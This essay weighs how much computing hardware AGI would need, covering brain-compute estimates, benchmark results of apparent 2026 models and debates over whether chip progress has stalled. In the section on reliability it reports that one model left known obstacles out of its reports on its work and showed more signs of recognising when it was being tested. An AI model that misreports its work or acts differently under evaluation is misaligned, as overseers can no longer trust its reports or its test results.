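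Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a more moderate argument in a 2018 interview that Byrnes quotes. He points out that a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess far better than any human, although people once thought that chess drew on all of a player's intelligence. Byrnes finds the comparison plausible because a network of under 50 million parameters is probably enough for superhuman chess, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thinks that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He finds it conceivable that an AI only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would do it better than people.

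Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, goes much further. In a conversation that Byrnes also quotes, he says a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though he doesn't know whether getting close would take them a hundred years or a thousand.

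The table compares these machines with Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The speeds of the older machines are rough.

| Who | Machine | Operations per second | Orders of magnitude below 10¹⁴ | Who writes the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | RTX 4090 | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 0.1 | People, three years after the method becomes common knowledge |
| McCarthy | Fastest computers of 1977 | 10⁸ | 6 | People who understand the mechanisms of thought |
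| Yudkowsky | Home computer of 1995 | 10⁸ | 6 | People, after a century or a millennium of work |
| Yudkowsky | Intel 286 | 2 × 10⁶ | 7.7 | A superintelligence |

One objection to the 286 claim is that the chip is too slow for vision. A 320-by-240 image has 76,800 pixels, and a simple filter does nine multiplications and nine additions for each. A 286 needs about 13 cycles for a multiplication and 7 for an addition, or 180 cycles per pixel. At 12.5 million cycles per second, one image takes 1.1 seconds, so the computer could not catch a ball. Byrnes finds this kind of objection plausible.

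The objection that a 286 is too slow to process images is weaker than it looks, because a program doesn't have to process every pixel. If it starts with one pixel in sixteen and then examines only the interesting part of the picture, the first pass takes 0.07 seconds. People can also think with their eyes closed, so although a 286 would be bad at watching the world in real time, it might still be able to think.

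Its limited memory is a bigger problem. A 286 can address only 16 MB. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for anyone to get by with so little stored knowledge, and that the chip is too slow to work out the missing facts as needed. His original limit for the brain, 10 GB, is about 600 times the 286's 16 MB. The same objection applies to home computers of 1995, which typically had 8 or 16 MB, plus a larger but far slower hard disk.

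Byrnes knows of no written justification for either of Yudkowsky's claims. The closest is a passage, discussed in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, in which Yudkowsky argues that the brain is badly engineered. He says that neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every spike, so the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. He adds that the brain's software for general intelligence is much younger than neurons, so it is unlikely to be anywhere near perfect.

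The energy figure doesn't show that a 286 would be enough. A brain that wastes energy on each operation still performs the operations, and the 286 would have to perform them too, unless a better algorithm could avoid them. The point about software is more relevant, but it doesn't establish whether better software could reduce the computation needed tenfold or a millionfold. Cannell replies that brains accomplish an enormous amount per cycle because neurons are so slow. A commenter answers that a superintelligence could use more hardware, which may be a good reason to fear superintelligence but doesn't support the claim that very little hardware would be enough.

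### The missing algorithm

All of these claims are about a program that nobody has written. Programs that run on a gaming card have become much more capable since 2023, but none of them does science at von Neumann's level. Neither this nor another twenty years without AGI would refute Byrnes, because his estimate begins only after someone discovers the method. He would be wrong if people built such an AGI and still needed hundreds of cards to run it three years later.

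Until then, the best available check is to compare a language model with the part of the brain that does similar work. Byrnes assumes that about 10% of the cortex handles language and the kind of general concepts GPT-3 handles. If the cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, that part uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a token and learn from it, a tenth as much. A commenter estimates 8 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain, which makes the two roughly equal.

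This is some evidence that artificial networks don't need vastly more arithmetic than neurons for the same kind of work. The evidence is weaker because nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 is equivalent to one human thought. Byrnes calls the comparison vague. He thinks people are set apart by their ability to figure out things they don't yet know how to do, and he has no artificial example of that ability to measure.

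He would reply to the lack of an example that the brain is one. Brains run human-level intelligence, so the algorithm exists, and a brain runs it on about 20 watts, while an RTX 4090 is rated for 450. This is a good answer to anyone who says that AGI is impossible or must take a planet's worth of electricity. It is weaker against doubts about the graphics card, because the brain only shows that such intelligence can run on a machine with 10¹⁴ synapses that store information and compute in the same place, and a graphics card isn't built that way.

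The wiki page *Moore's Law* reproduces an argument against treating the brain's speed as the amount of computation that AGI will need. Nobody thinks that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, as the brain does, because computers and brains use energy in such different ways. They use computation in different ways too. The argument applies equally to treating the brain's speed as the most that AGI could need. The brain's 10¹⁴ spikes a second don't prove that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be enough, just as its 20 watts don't prove that a 20-watt computer would be.

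The existence proof also doesn't show whether people could find an efficient version of the algorithm in three years. Byrnes's 75% is therefore mostly a judgement about how simple the algorithm is and how well it would suit a chip. His calculation makes it reasonable to think a gaming computer might be enough, but 75% seems too confident because his argument includes an unexplained factor of a hundred.

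The exact card matters little for many purposes. Byrnes points out that in 2023 anyone could rent eight linked A100s for less than $10 an hour, so even if he had underestimated the computing power needed by a factor of ten, an AI as capable as John von Neumann would cost less than most workers. If he had underestimated it by a factor of a thousand, a gaming computer would be useless for running such an AI, but Colossus 2 is more than a thousand times as fast as a thousand RTX 4090s.

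## The view that today's data centres are enough

Someone who thinks Byrnes is wrong by several orders of magnitude can still hold that existing data centres are enough for AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took this position on 31 October 2024, when he and his colleagues answered questions on Reddit. A user asked whether AGI was achievable with known hardware or would take something entirely different. Altman's whole reply, as quoted in AIwire's *Sam Altman Says No GPT-5 This Year in Reddit AMA* (2024), was "We believe it is achievable with current hardware."

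Altman gave no number and didn't say what he meant by AGI. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*, called the claim "bold but largely meaningless", partly because people dispute the definition. Altman may have meant only that AGI needs no new kind of machine, in which case it could still need far more of the existing kind. In the same session, he mentioned limited computing power as one reason OpenAI couldn't release everything it wanted to.

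### What the laboratories claim to have built

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told a press briefing, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), the company thinks Astra probably marks the arrival of AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, said Astra was the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 processors (Franzen writes "DBUs", presumably meaning GPUs). Colossus 2 has at least 440,000 accelerators, so if Astra falls short of AGI, a company could probably do a larger training run on existing chips.

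OpenAI gives more exact definitions for its claims about automated research. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps as much as a very good assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer would have helped each OpenAI researcher in 2024. The "Critical" threshold is fully automated research, which a model reaches by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

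OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, its first released model at the High threshold. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes this rating from the safety report and lists the tests behind it, which include finding out why an experiment failed, writing faster programs for an OpenAI chip and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. He thinks the tests don't give a full picture on their own but are adequate when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

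OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the safety report on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, because self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which it listed no outside evaluators. The paper also criticises the framework for never defining a "generation" of models.

Even if the rating is right, a model at the High threshold assists researchers rather than replacing them. That is some reason to doubt an announcement of AGI, although "most economically valuable work" need not include AI research. Google DeepMind's researchers are more cautious than Brockman. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that AGI may come within a decade or less but could take longer, and that the automation of AI research has only just begun.

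### What a working system would prove

Most estimates so far have had to convert some property of brains into an amount of arithmetic on a chip. A working AI makes this conversion unnecessary. If a system on existing hardware does everything that a definition of AGI requires, that hardware is enough to run AGI in that sense. If the developer also trained the system on existing hardware, that hardware is enough for training too.

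If a system passes the test, then R, the speed AGI requires, is no higher than the speed of the machine that ran it. That limit can't be calculated unless the company reveals how much hardware one copy of the system uses. A failure doesn't establish a minimum for R, because a better program might have succeeded on the same machine.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how AGI is defined. A perfect score on a test proves that the hardware was enough for that test, but people who doubt that the test measures general intelligence can accept this without concluding anything about AGI.

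### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come with no instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs.

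The score also depends on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that they fit into its working memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores and costs (to the nearest $100) on the test's semi-private games in both:

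| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

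Astra scores 34 percentage points higher with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this comparison. It also warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because those scores come from different set-ups.

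OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra came out. The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly on these simple-looking games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low scores to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. Once OpenAI turned on the two settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

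Neither setting makes the chips faster. For the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. At least on this test, the earlier scores were low because the models needed a better way to keep track of what they had already worked out, not because computers were too weak.

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. It calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness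 too.

### Mathematics and long tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, which runs the test, published a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on this version. The result shows that existing hardware can run a system that solves very hard problems when someone else has chosen them and confirmed that they have answers. The test doesn't measure the ability to choose a problem worth solving, which is also part of a mathematician's job.

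METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures how long a task a system can handle. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The curve it fits to the results has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β says how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human hours, and a model with a horizon of 16 hours may finish such a task much faster than that.

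In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure reflects the limits of the test more than those of the model. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that companies stop development when the horizon reaches two months, which is about 330 hours of work and about twenty times the longest horizon METR can reliably measure. METR's measurements therefore can't show whether existing hardware is enough for a system that carries out a project of several months, which is ordinary work for a scientist.

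Genewein and colleagues list much larger tasks that AI systems completed in 2026. OpenAI's models produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Another project translated 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. OpenAI also reported finding and checking nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. These examples are better evidence about real work than a puzzle score, but they are successes that somebody chose to publish, so we can't tell from them how often similar attempts fail.

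### What an employer would find missing

A worker who does excellent work on some days and makes things up on others is hard to employ. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If all the questions were equally hard and the errors independent, this would correspond to 91% accuracy on a single attempt. By Barak's arithmetic for jobs with many steps, a system with 91% accuracy per step would complete twenty steps without a mistake only 15% of the time.

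The original Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra describes a different kind of unreliability. The newer model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, as thezvi notes. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its test results may be a poor guide to how it behaves at other times.

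More hardware can sometimes make a system more reliable. If a program can check the answer, as with a proof in Lean, the system can make ten attempts and keep one that passes. This takes ten times the computation, which a data centre can easily supply for important work. Extra attempts don't help much with an investment memo that no program can check, or with a task on which the model makes the same mistake every time. Those tasks need a better method of training or checking.

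Learning on the job is another gap. Astra can learn the rules of a new game within minutes, but a language model's parameters normally stay the same after training, so it can keep what it learns only as notes or saved reasoning. An employee who has spent a year at a company knows a lot that nobody has written down. No ARC-AGI-3 game lasts long enough to test this kind of knowledge.

Faster chips probably would not close this gap. Updating a neural network on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as just processing it, so continuous learning would only about triple the computation needed to run the model, although each employer might also need a separate copy, which would take a lot of memory. A bigger problem is that training a network on new material can damage what it learned earlier, and researchers have no generally accepted way to prevent this over years of use.

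Physical work has barely begun to catch up. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a robot outside a laboratory, but it means one failure in 25 at a single, repetitive job. AI is therefore still far from meeting a definition of AGI that includes greasing a car, as Minsky's did. Robots mostly lack practice and good hands. Their chips have to be fast enough to react in time, but a faster processor alone would not be expected to turn a warehouse robot into a mechanic.

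### LeCun's and Marcus's objections

Some researchers think such gaps reflect a deeper mistake. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he instead proposed a system that would learn how the world works largely by watching it, predict the consequences of possible actions in abstract terms and choose the action with the best outcome.

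LeCun's objection is to the method. If he is right, a language model will never become an AGI however many chips a company buys, but the same chips might run the system he proposes. Nobody knows how much computation that system would need. Training on video could make it need more than a language model, while predicting in abstract terms, without filling in every pixel, could make it need less. His objection defeats the claim that Astra has already proved the hardware sufficient, but it does not refute Altman's 2024 claim.

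Within days of Astra's release, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, disputed that it was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he argued for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, stored knowledge and reasoning about a model of the world. He is also asking for a different method, and it needn't take much more computation, since conventional programs already manipulate symbols with very little.

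Astra's behaviour in the games resembles part of what Marcus asked for. It invented a compact notation for recording objects, rules and plans. In another harness, PRO-LONG, it could also write and run its own code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint work of the model and its tools. A follower of Marcus could take this as evidence that neural networks need symbolic programs, and a defender of language models could reply that the network wrote the programs, but in either case the combination ran on existing computers.

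OpenAI's own definition of AGI raises another objection, because it concerns paid work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, so the game scores leave open whether Astra meets the definition. OpenAI did report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than the original on a new internal version of GDPval, but that gain doesn't establish that either model outperforms people at most paid work.

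These objections give no reason to think that data centres are too slow, but they weaken the claim that a working system has already shown that they are fast enough. A sceptic about hardware can still argue that the missing abilities will need far more computation, and only a system with those abilities could prove otherwise.

### What the hardest tasks cost

ARC-AGI-3 allows a rare direct comparison with human pay, because ARC Prize paid its testers. They received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games a session, so each attempt cost about $12.78, or $17.78 if the tester completed the game.

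Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough for ARC Prize to pay people for about 1,060 successful attempts. The public part of the test has only 25 games. Even if the semi-private part had a hundred, Astra would have cost $188 per game, about ten times as much as a successful human attempt. That human figure leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If people complete half the games they try, each completed game costs about $31, and Astra is six times as expensive. With fewer than a hundred games, Astra's cost per game would be higher.

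ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with that of the energy a tester's brain uses, which would be about 0.07 cents per game at ordinary electricity prices. An employer couldn't hire a person for that amount, and the comparison is uneven because Astra's price also covers chips, buildings and whatever profit OpenAI makes.

IBTimes UK reports that in OpenAI's comparisons on professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. The comparison is slightly uneven because Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 5.2 points higher than the original Astra, at less than a third of its cost. OpenAI had cut its price per token by only 20%, so if the estimate uses its standard prices, most of the saving must have come from using well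 under half as many tokens. The two Astra models came out less than eleven weeks apart, too short a time for better chips to explain much of the improvement.

These ratios don't show whether the model's work costs less than a person's, which depends on how long a professional would need for the same assignments and how long someone must spend checking the model's output. Genewein and colleagues list projects that were possible only at high cost, but they expect the cost of running a fixed workload to fall at least fourfold a year. If Astra's price on ARC-AGI-3 fell at that rate, and the hundred-game assumption is roughly right, it would match the price of a successful human attempt in under two years.

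## The view that chips will stop improving before AGI

A fourfold yearly fall in the cost of AI depends partly on better chips, and Tim Dettmers thinks chips have almost stopped improving. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and is best known for methods of running language models with fewer bits per number. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), a blog post from December of that year, he argues that computers will hit their physical limits before they reach AGI. His argument has five premises:

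1. Moving data costs more than computing with it, and the difference grows as transistors shrink.
2. The performance that a dollar buys in GPUs peaked around 2018. Manufacturers have since added features that each bring a gain only once.
3. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources.
4. GPUs used to improve exponentially, which kept the cost of this progress manageable. Now the cost itself grows exponentially.
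5. Improvements to racks and data centres will run out in 2026 or 2027, and AI companies have one or two more years of scaling left.

Dettmers's conclusion also depends on AGI needing more computing power than those last years of scaling will provide, but he never says how much it needs. If Byrnes is right about the brain, a gaming computer would be enough even if chips stopped improving now.

### Why Dettmers expects a limit

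A processor keeps the data it is using in small memories called caches. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower because they are farther from the arithmetic units. Dettmers says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but improve data movement less. He thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, two thousand times the 8-bit speed of a B300, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

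He exaggerates when he says memory takes up almost all of a chip, since arithmetic circuits filled 39% of Google's second TPU. But his general point is well established. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reading a byte from a chip's separate main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading it from on-chip memory.

Dettmers lists six one-off features: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips beside the processor), a unit that fetches data in the background, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. Few bits are left to remove, since the basic 4-bit format that NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* describes has only 15 different values and needs extra scaling numbers to be useful. Dettmers did some of the research on which formats work best at 4 bits. He expects further changes to save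 memory but reduce speed, or the reverse.

His claim about exponential resources is easier to examine as a formula. Suppose that

P = a + b × log₁₀ C

where P is a system's performance, C is the computation that went into it, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in computation then adds the same amount, b, to performance. If a dollar buys g times as much computation every year and spending stays the same, performance rises by b × log₁₀ g a year. Once chips stop improving, g is 1, and only more spending can raise performance.

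Dettmers thinks the same pattern holds in every field. He says that physicists build ever more expensive machines to learn less and less, and that new ideas in a field overlap so much with old ones that each adds little. He also thinks the transformer, the standard design of language models, is already close to the best that physics allows, because it combines the simplest way of processing nearby information with the simplest way of gathering distant information. If so, nobody can make up for a lack of faster chips with a much better design. The transformer's simplicity may explain why it suits existing chips, but it doesn't show that every other method would need as much computation.

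He compares computers with the human brain, which he thinks has also reached a limit. If brains were larger, he says, a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply both her own brain and her child's. But a data centre's power isn't limited by what one person can digest. Colossus 2 uses 946 MW, as much power as 47 million human brains.

Dettmers also requires an AGI to do physical work. He thinks robots learn much as language models do, with each further gain needing far more data, and that physical-world data costs too much to collect. Factories already use specialised machines, and he considers most of the unsolved tasks, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, not worth automating. This part of his case doesn't depend on chips. Someone who counts only remote jobs, as Barak does, could accept everything Dettmers says about hardware and still expect AGI. Dettmers doesn't doubt that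 AI is useful, and wrote in January 2026 that AI agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text.

### Hennessy's milder position

John Hennessy, who shared the 2017 Turing Award for his work on processor design, agrees with Dettmers about the past but is less pessimistic about the future. In his January 2026 talk, he said rapid progress in general-purpose processors ended in about 2012. Chips specialised for AI then took over, and he thinks their first decade is nearly finished and engineers have already made most of the easy gains.

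Hennessy doubts that enlarging existing models will lead to AGI. He wants new algorithms, new models, new chip designs and better manufacturing, with engineers designing all of these together. He still tentatively expects AGI in five to ten years. He and Dettmers disagree mainly about how much redesign can achieve. Dettmers thinks the best designs are already in use, while Hennessy asks whether general intelligence might need a better model than neural networks.

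### Fu's reply: most of the speed goes unused

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers within days. Fu works at the University of California, San Diego, and at Together AI, which sells computing power for AI. According to Together AI's summary of his post in *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20% chip utilisation, and finished models often run at less than 10%.

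A training run at 20% utilisation would go five times as fast at full utilisation. This is a gain of 0.7 orders of magnitude, about a third of the two needed for a hundredfold gain. A finished model that runs at 5% could gain a factor of 20, and only one that runs at 1% could gain a factor of 100. But full utilisation is unrealistic. Forecasters often assume 40% for training, which would only double the speed.

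Much of this unused speed results from the problem Dettmers describes. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units sit idle for most of that time. Programmers can reduce the idle time by serving many users with each read, but they can't eliminate it. Dettmers and Fu debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dettmers stressed the movement of data and Fu the speed that better software could recover. Both can be right, because software can recover only some of the speed.

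Companies can get more computing power from the chips they already have by using them more fully. xAI, the company behind Colossus 2, had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and a utilisation of around 11%, according to an internal memo described by The Information. Raising utilisation to even 20% would have added as much computing power as about 400,000 more GPUs running at the same 11%.

Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) mentions some good results from training at 8 bits and even at 4, mainly with generative models. The gain could be more than twofold on the newest chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists the B300 at 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits and 14 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits.

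Finally, he argues that a model reflects the hardware its developers had when they trained it, so the models of 2025 are weak evidence of what the newest clusters can do. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason why models lag behind hardware. He estimates that Nvidia's older eight-chip servers have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of memory, while its newer 72-chip racks have 14 to 20. Large models run much more cheaply on the racks, and he expected OpenAI to keep its main model small until it had enough of them, in mid to late 2026.

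Together, these gains could make each chip fourteen times as productive as an H100, the chip that many developers used before the current generation. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits, or 4 × 10¹⁴ at 20% utilisation. A B300 training with 4-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would perform 5.6 × 10¹⁵. A company could then get a hundredfold gain by using seven times as many chips, without any chip better than the B300. The calculation is optimistic because 4-bit arithmetic finishes sooner and leaves the chip waiting for data even more often, which makes 40% utilisation harder to achieve.

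Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, goes further in *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He argues that designing the model, its low-level programs and the chip together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take almost seven doublings, and they would have to be independent. Dettmers's remark about overlapping ideas applies here, since the gains from two improvements that reduce the same wait for memory don't multiply.

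### Did GPUs peak in 2018?

The record contradicts Dettmers's claim about performance per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. Its measure multiplies a chip's speed by its precision in bits, so doubling the speed by halving the precision doesn't count as progress. By the same measure, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016.

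His dates don't match the chips' history either. Del Sozzo and colleagues record that Nvidia's data-centre chips got 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, so half of the features that supposedly kept GPUs improving after 2018 were already in those chips by then.

A better test of his idea is to compare the A100 of 2020 with the GB200 of 2024, since both have tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory. On Epoch AI's figures, the GB200 gives about 2.7 times as much performance per dollar, a gain of 28% a year. Chips have kept improving since gaining these one-off features, but at little more than half the headline rate.

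Gains in energy efficiency have slowed similarly. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) puts the energy for a trillion 16-bit operations at 14.14 joules on the P100 (2016), 1.28 on the A100 (2020) and 0.44 on the B200 (2024). By these figures, efficiency rose by 82% a year from 2016 to 2020 and by 31% a year from 2020 to 2024. The paper's single trend for the whole period, a fall of 31% a year in energy per operation, hides this slowdown.

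Two estimates of growth in chip speed also differ about as much as one would expect if Dettmers were partly right. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's top data-centre chips grew by 69% a year from 2007 to 2025. They count tensor cores from 2017 on and use 32-bit speeds for the years before Nvidia offered 16-bit arithmetic. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds growth of 36% a year, before additional gains from tensor cores and new number formats. On a logarithmic scale, 36% is about three-fifths of 69%. The other two-fifths may come largely from one-off features, although the two studies also cover different chips.

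Chips' performance per dollar did improve slowly for a time, but that lull ended more than a year before Dettmers wrote his post. The H100 arrived two years after the A100 but, adjusted for precision, gave only about 27% more performance per dollar in 2023. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose by just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

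Chip prices also include the seller's profit. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google gets the chip from its manufacturing partners at close to cost, while Nvidia's customers pay a large margin. If competition reduced that margin, buyers would get more computing power for their money even if chips stopped improving.

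The evidence on memory supports Dettmers much more strongly. The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's top chips grew by 30% a year, but their prices grew by 23%, so bandwidth per dollar rose by only 5.6% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues also consider it implausible that manufacturers can keep cutting the number of bits used for each number. They criticise estimates of GPU progress that mix 16-bit and 4-bit speeds. Those estimates are nearly twice as high as their own.

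### Better chips or more chips?

If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, it takes

years = log 100 / log g

to grow a hundredfold. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times a year over six decades. They put the growth in spending on AI hardware at 2.5 times a year over the last decade, and that of the computation in the largest training runs at 4 times. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, supplies the rate for energy.

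| What grows | Factor per year | Years to a hundredfold gain | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per dollar, Nvidia's top chips | 1.056 | 85 | Better memory |
| Performance per dollar, A100 to GB200 | 1.28 | 19 | Better chips, without the one-off features |
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | 1.4 | 14 | Better chips |
| Performance per dollar, long-run trend | 1.5 | 11 | Better chips |
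| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5 | 5 | Buying more |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4 | 3.3 | Mostly buying more |
| Growth slightly above that trend | 5 | 3 | Mostly buying more |

Home computers will take at least eleven years to become a hundred times faster at the same price, and nineteen if manufacturers have no new one-off features to add. An AI company can get a hundredfold speedup in three to five years because it can also buy more chips. For example, between Google's second TPU, from 2017, and its seventh, from 2025, the 16-bit speed of one chip rose fiftyfold and the number of chips in a cluster rose from 256 to 9,216, according to Hennessy's figures. The whole cluster became 1,800 times as fast, growing about 2.5-fold a year, and roughly half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from adding chips.

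If performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year and spending grows 2.5-fold, the compute used in the largest training runs increases a hundredfold in three and a half years. Better chips account for a factor of about four, and higher spending for the remaining factor of 24. If chips stopped improving but spending kept growing at the same rate, the same increase would take five years. A complete halt in chip progress, which would be worse than any slowdown on record, would therefore delay training runs of that size by only a year and a half.

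Money is therefore more likely than chip quality to limit scaling. If the cost of the largest site grew 2.5-fold every year from the $35.8 billion of Colossus 2, it would pass $100 billion in just over a year and $1 trillion in less than four. Barak doubted that anyone would pay more than $100 billion to train one system. If Barak is right, Dettmers could be right that scaling has one or two years left, even though he is wrong about GPUs. But a company can use a site for many training runs and for serving paying customers, so it may be willing to spend much more on a site than on any single system.

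### Power, supply and transistors

A site with a hundred times the speed of Colossus 2, built from the same chips, would cost $3.6 trillion and use 95 gigawatts, about a fifth of the average electricity consumption of the United States. If a company built up to that speed over three and a half years while chips improved at their usual rates, the site would cost about $870 billion and use 29 gigawatts, about the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. This is physically possible, but utilities normally take years to build power stations and transmission lines, so electricity may run short before chips do.

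A home computer reaches the power limit much sooner. An RTX 5090 uses 575 W, and a household socket can supply only a few of them. Further gains have to come from better energy efficiency, which takes 14 years to improve a hundredfold at 40% a year.

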